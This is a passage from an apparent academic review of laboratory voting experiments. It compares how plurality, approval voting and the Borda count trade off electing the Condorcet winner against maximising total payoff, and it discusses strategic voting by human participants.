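With Granic's payoffs, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner also maximises welfare. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier's small-group elections are more useful for separating the two criteria because they vary the payoffs. The voters form three pairs, each with its own favourite option. They are also offered an option that pays everyone equally, an "efficient" option with the highest total payoff, or both.

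| Option | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Total for all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pair's favourite | 95 | 55 | 45 | 390 |
| Second pair's favourite | 45 | 95 | 55 | 390 |
| Third pair's favourite | 55 | 45 | 95 | 390 |
| Equal option | 65 | 65 | 65 | 390 |
| Efficient option, good for two pairs | 90 | 80 | 40 | 420 |
| Efficient option, good for one pair | 62 | 58 | 90 | 420 |

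Thirty groups of six voted under all three rules. Everyone knew the whole payoff table, and nobody saw a result until the end.

When the equal option is the only compromise, it beats each of the others by 4 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. Plurality elected it in 38.9 percent of elections, approval voting in 74.2 percent and Borda in 96.7 percent. Every option gives the voters the same total payoff, so the three rules tie on welfare despite their large differences in Condorcet efficiency.

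When the only compromise is the efficient option that is good for two pairs, there is no Condorcet winner, so the rules can be compared only on welfare. Approval voting elected the efficient option 55 percent of the time, Borda 38 percent and plurality 33 percent. The average totals were about 406, 401 and 400, and the difference between Borda and plurality was not significant.

Adding the equal option to those four lowers welfare under Borda. Borda voters elected it 65 percent of the time and the efficient option about 26 percent, while approval voters elected the efficient option 58 percent of the time. For plurality, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier report that the pairs' favourites won 54 percent of the time and that the equal option won less often than under approval voting. The efficient option therefore won between 23 and 46 percent of the time under plurality, so plurality may well have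 beaten Borda on total payments. Even if it did, this would not reproduce Bassi's result on both criteria, because there is still no Condorcet winner.

In the closest test of that result, the equal option is the Condorcet winner and the efficient option, now good for only one pair, is the utilitarian winner. A rule could therefore do best on welfare by missing the Condorcet winner, but plurality came last on both criteria. It elected one of the pairs' favourites 70 percent of the time, and most of its other winners were the equal option. Approval voting elected the equal option 58 percent of the time and Borda 73 percent, and each elected the efficient option in about a quarter of elections, significantly more often than plurality. Under plurality, many voters in the third pair abandoned the efficient option, apparently because they thought it could not win.

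### Cases closer to Bassi's pattern

Plurality looks better when the largest group also has the most at stake. In another experiment, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier replaced the three pairs with groups of 8, 9 and 13, making electorates of 30. The options were each group's favourite, the equal option, and the option that was good for two pairs and had been efficient with pairs. With the new group sizes, the largest group's favourite has the highest total, 2,080, compared with 1,960 for the formerly efficient option and 1,950 for the equal one.

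Plurality elected one of the three groups' favourites in 92.6 percent of elections, and sincere plurality would always elect the largest group's. Approval voting and Borda mostly elected the equal option. Plurality had the highest average total welfare of the three rules if the largest group's favourite took more than about 61 percent of the three favourites' wins under plurality. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier describe the equal option as the socially desirable outcome and plurality's winners as extreme, which is reasonable if one cares about equality, but total welfare supports the opposite judgement. There is again no Condorcet winner, because the equal option loses to the formerly efficient one, the formerly efficient one loses to the smallest group's favourite, and that favourite loses to the equal option.

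Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and García-Segarra (2025), in *The framing of elections*, found a pattern closer to Bassi's, although they were studying something else. They had 144 participants vote in groups of six, and called them "cooperators" in half the groups and "competitors" in the other half. In one of their two payoff tables, option C pays each voter 60, for a total of 360, and is the Condorcet winner. Option D pays two voters 80 and the other four 55, for the highest total, 380. Options A and B total 310 and 300.

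With these payoffs, and among "cooperators", plurality elected the utilitarian winner, D, much more often than approval voting did. It elected the Condorcet winner, C, less often, although this difference falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level. The pattern was the same in Bassi's experiment.

It is less clear whether plurality also had the higher average total. Electing D instead of C raises the total by 20 units, but electing A or B instead of C lowers it by 50 or 60. Plurality has the higher average only if its extra wins for D outnumber its extra wins for A and B by about three to one. If all six voters vote sincerely, A, B and D tie with two votes each, and a random draw among them gives an average total of only 330.

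Calling the participants "competitors" made C win less often under plurality but had no significant effect under approval voting. The change came mainly from voters whose favourite also had the highest total, who could tell themselves that they were serving the common good. If one word in the instructions can change how often plurality elects the Condorcet winner, small differences in procedure could affect comparisons between laboratories.

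In the second payoff table, D is both the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner, and the rules did not clearly differ in how often they elected it.

### How often people manipulate the Borda count

Simulations of small groups often assume that a voter who can gain by burying a rival will do so. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested this with 144 participants in committees of three. If all three members voted sincerely, Borda would elect the Condorcet winner, but one member, whose second choice was that candidate, could elect their own favourite by ranking the Condorcet winner last.

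When this member knew the others' preferences but not their ballots, only 11 to 17 percent cast a ballot that would have worked against sincere opponents. When the member also saw the ballots, 50 to 52 percent of those who could gain by manipulating did so. Kube and Puppe regard this as an upper bound for real elections, which are more complicated. The two candidates have the same total in every version of the experiment, so a successful manipulation lowers Condorcet efficiency without changing welfare.

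Almost half of the members who knew only the preferences put their second choice first instead. Burying that candidate would leave their favourite only one point ahead of two others, so a single unexpected ballot could elect someone worse. Promoting the second choice would give it a safe lead of three points. Several said afterwards that they wanted to keep their third or fourth choice from winning.

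Granic's Borda voters, who had up to 24 elections to learn, voted strategically more often. Fewer than half of their ballots were sincere. In 22 to 24 percent, voters kept their favourite on top but gave points to their least-liked candidate, usually to hurt a rival. In 19 to 25 percent, they put their second choice first, nearly always to help D. More than half of the 112 Borda participants used both tactics at different times. The two tactics largely cancelled out, and D still won 72 to 73 percent of the elections. Lehtinen found the same counterbalancing in his simulations, although in Granic's elections D was a compromise candidate whom everybody ranked second.

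Granic's participants often misreported their preferences under Borda and still elected the best candidate, so heavy misreporting doesn't have to ruin Borda's results. If it did in Bassi's elections, that was probably because of her preference profiles.

### What differed between the experiments

The main designs compare as follows:

| Experiment | Voters per election | What voters knew about the others | Results between elections |
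| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granic | 7 | All payoffs, or none | Yes |
| Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier | 6, 30 or 1,200 | All payoffs | No |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | 6 | All payoffs | No |
| Kube and Puppe | 3 | One voter knew the others' preferences, and sometimes their ballots | No |

Group size seems to matter least. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, whose experiments had 5,820 participants in all, repeated two of their payoff tables with electorates of 1,200. In the table where the equal option is the Condorcet winner and the efficient option is good for a minority, plurality elected one group's favourite. The equal option won under Borda and under approval voting, where it received 725 approvals. The winners under all three rules had the same total payoff, 78,000 units, so plurality again missed the Condorcet winner without lowering total welfare. But each rule had only one such election,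 despite the large number of voters.

Granic varied only voters' information and found that it matters a great deal for plurality and little for Borda. Experience also helped plurality most, because its voters had the most to learn. Experiments in which participants vote only once, or never see a result, may therefore make plurality look worse than it would be in regular elections.

The kind of election may matter more than any of these. Granic reports that in his elections, no further votes become dominated after the first round of removing dominated votes. Under plurality, three of the four candidates can then win in equilibrium, so voters have to guess which one the others will choose. Voters faced a similar problem in the experiments of Forsythe and colleagues and of Bouton and colleagues. Bassi chose elections in which repeatedly removing dominated votes leaves a single result, so careful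 voters never have to guess. Not having to guess would help plurality in particular, since a plurality voter can support only one candidate and wastes the vote by choosing the wrong one. This could explain why plurality did better on welfare in her laboratory than in most others, but no experiment here has tested it by comparing the two kinds of election with the same payments.
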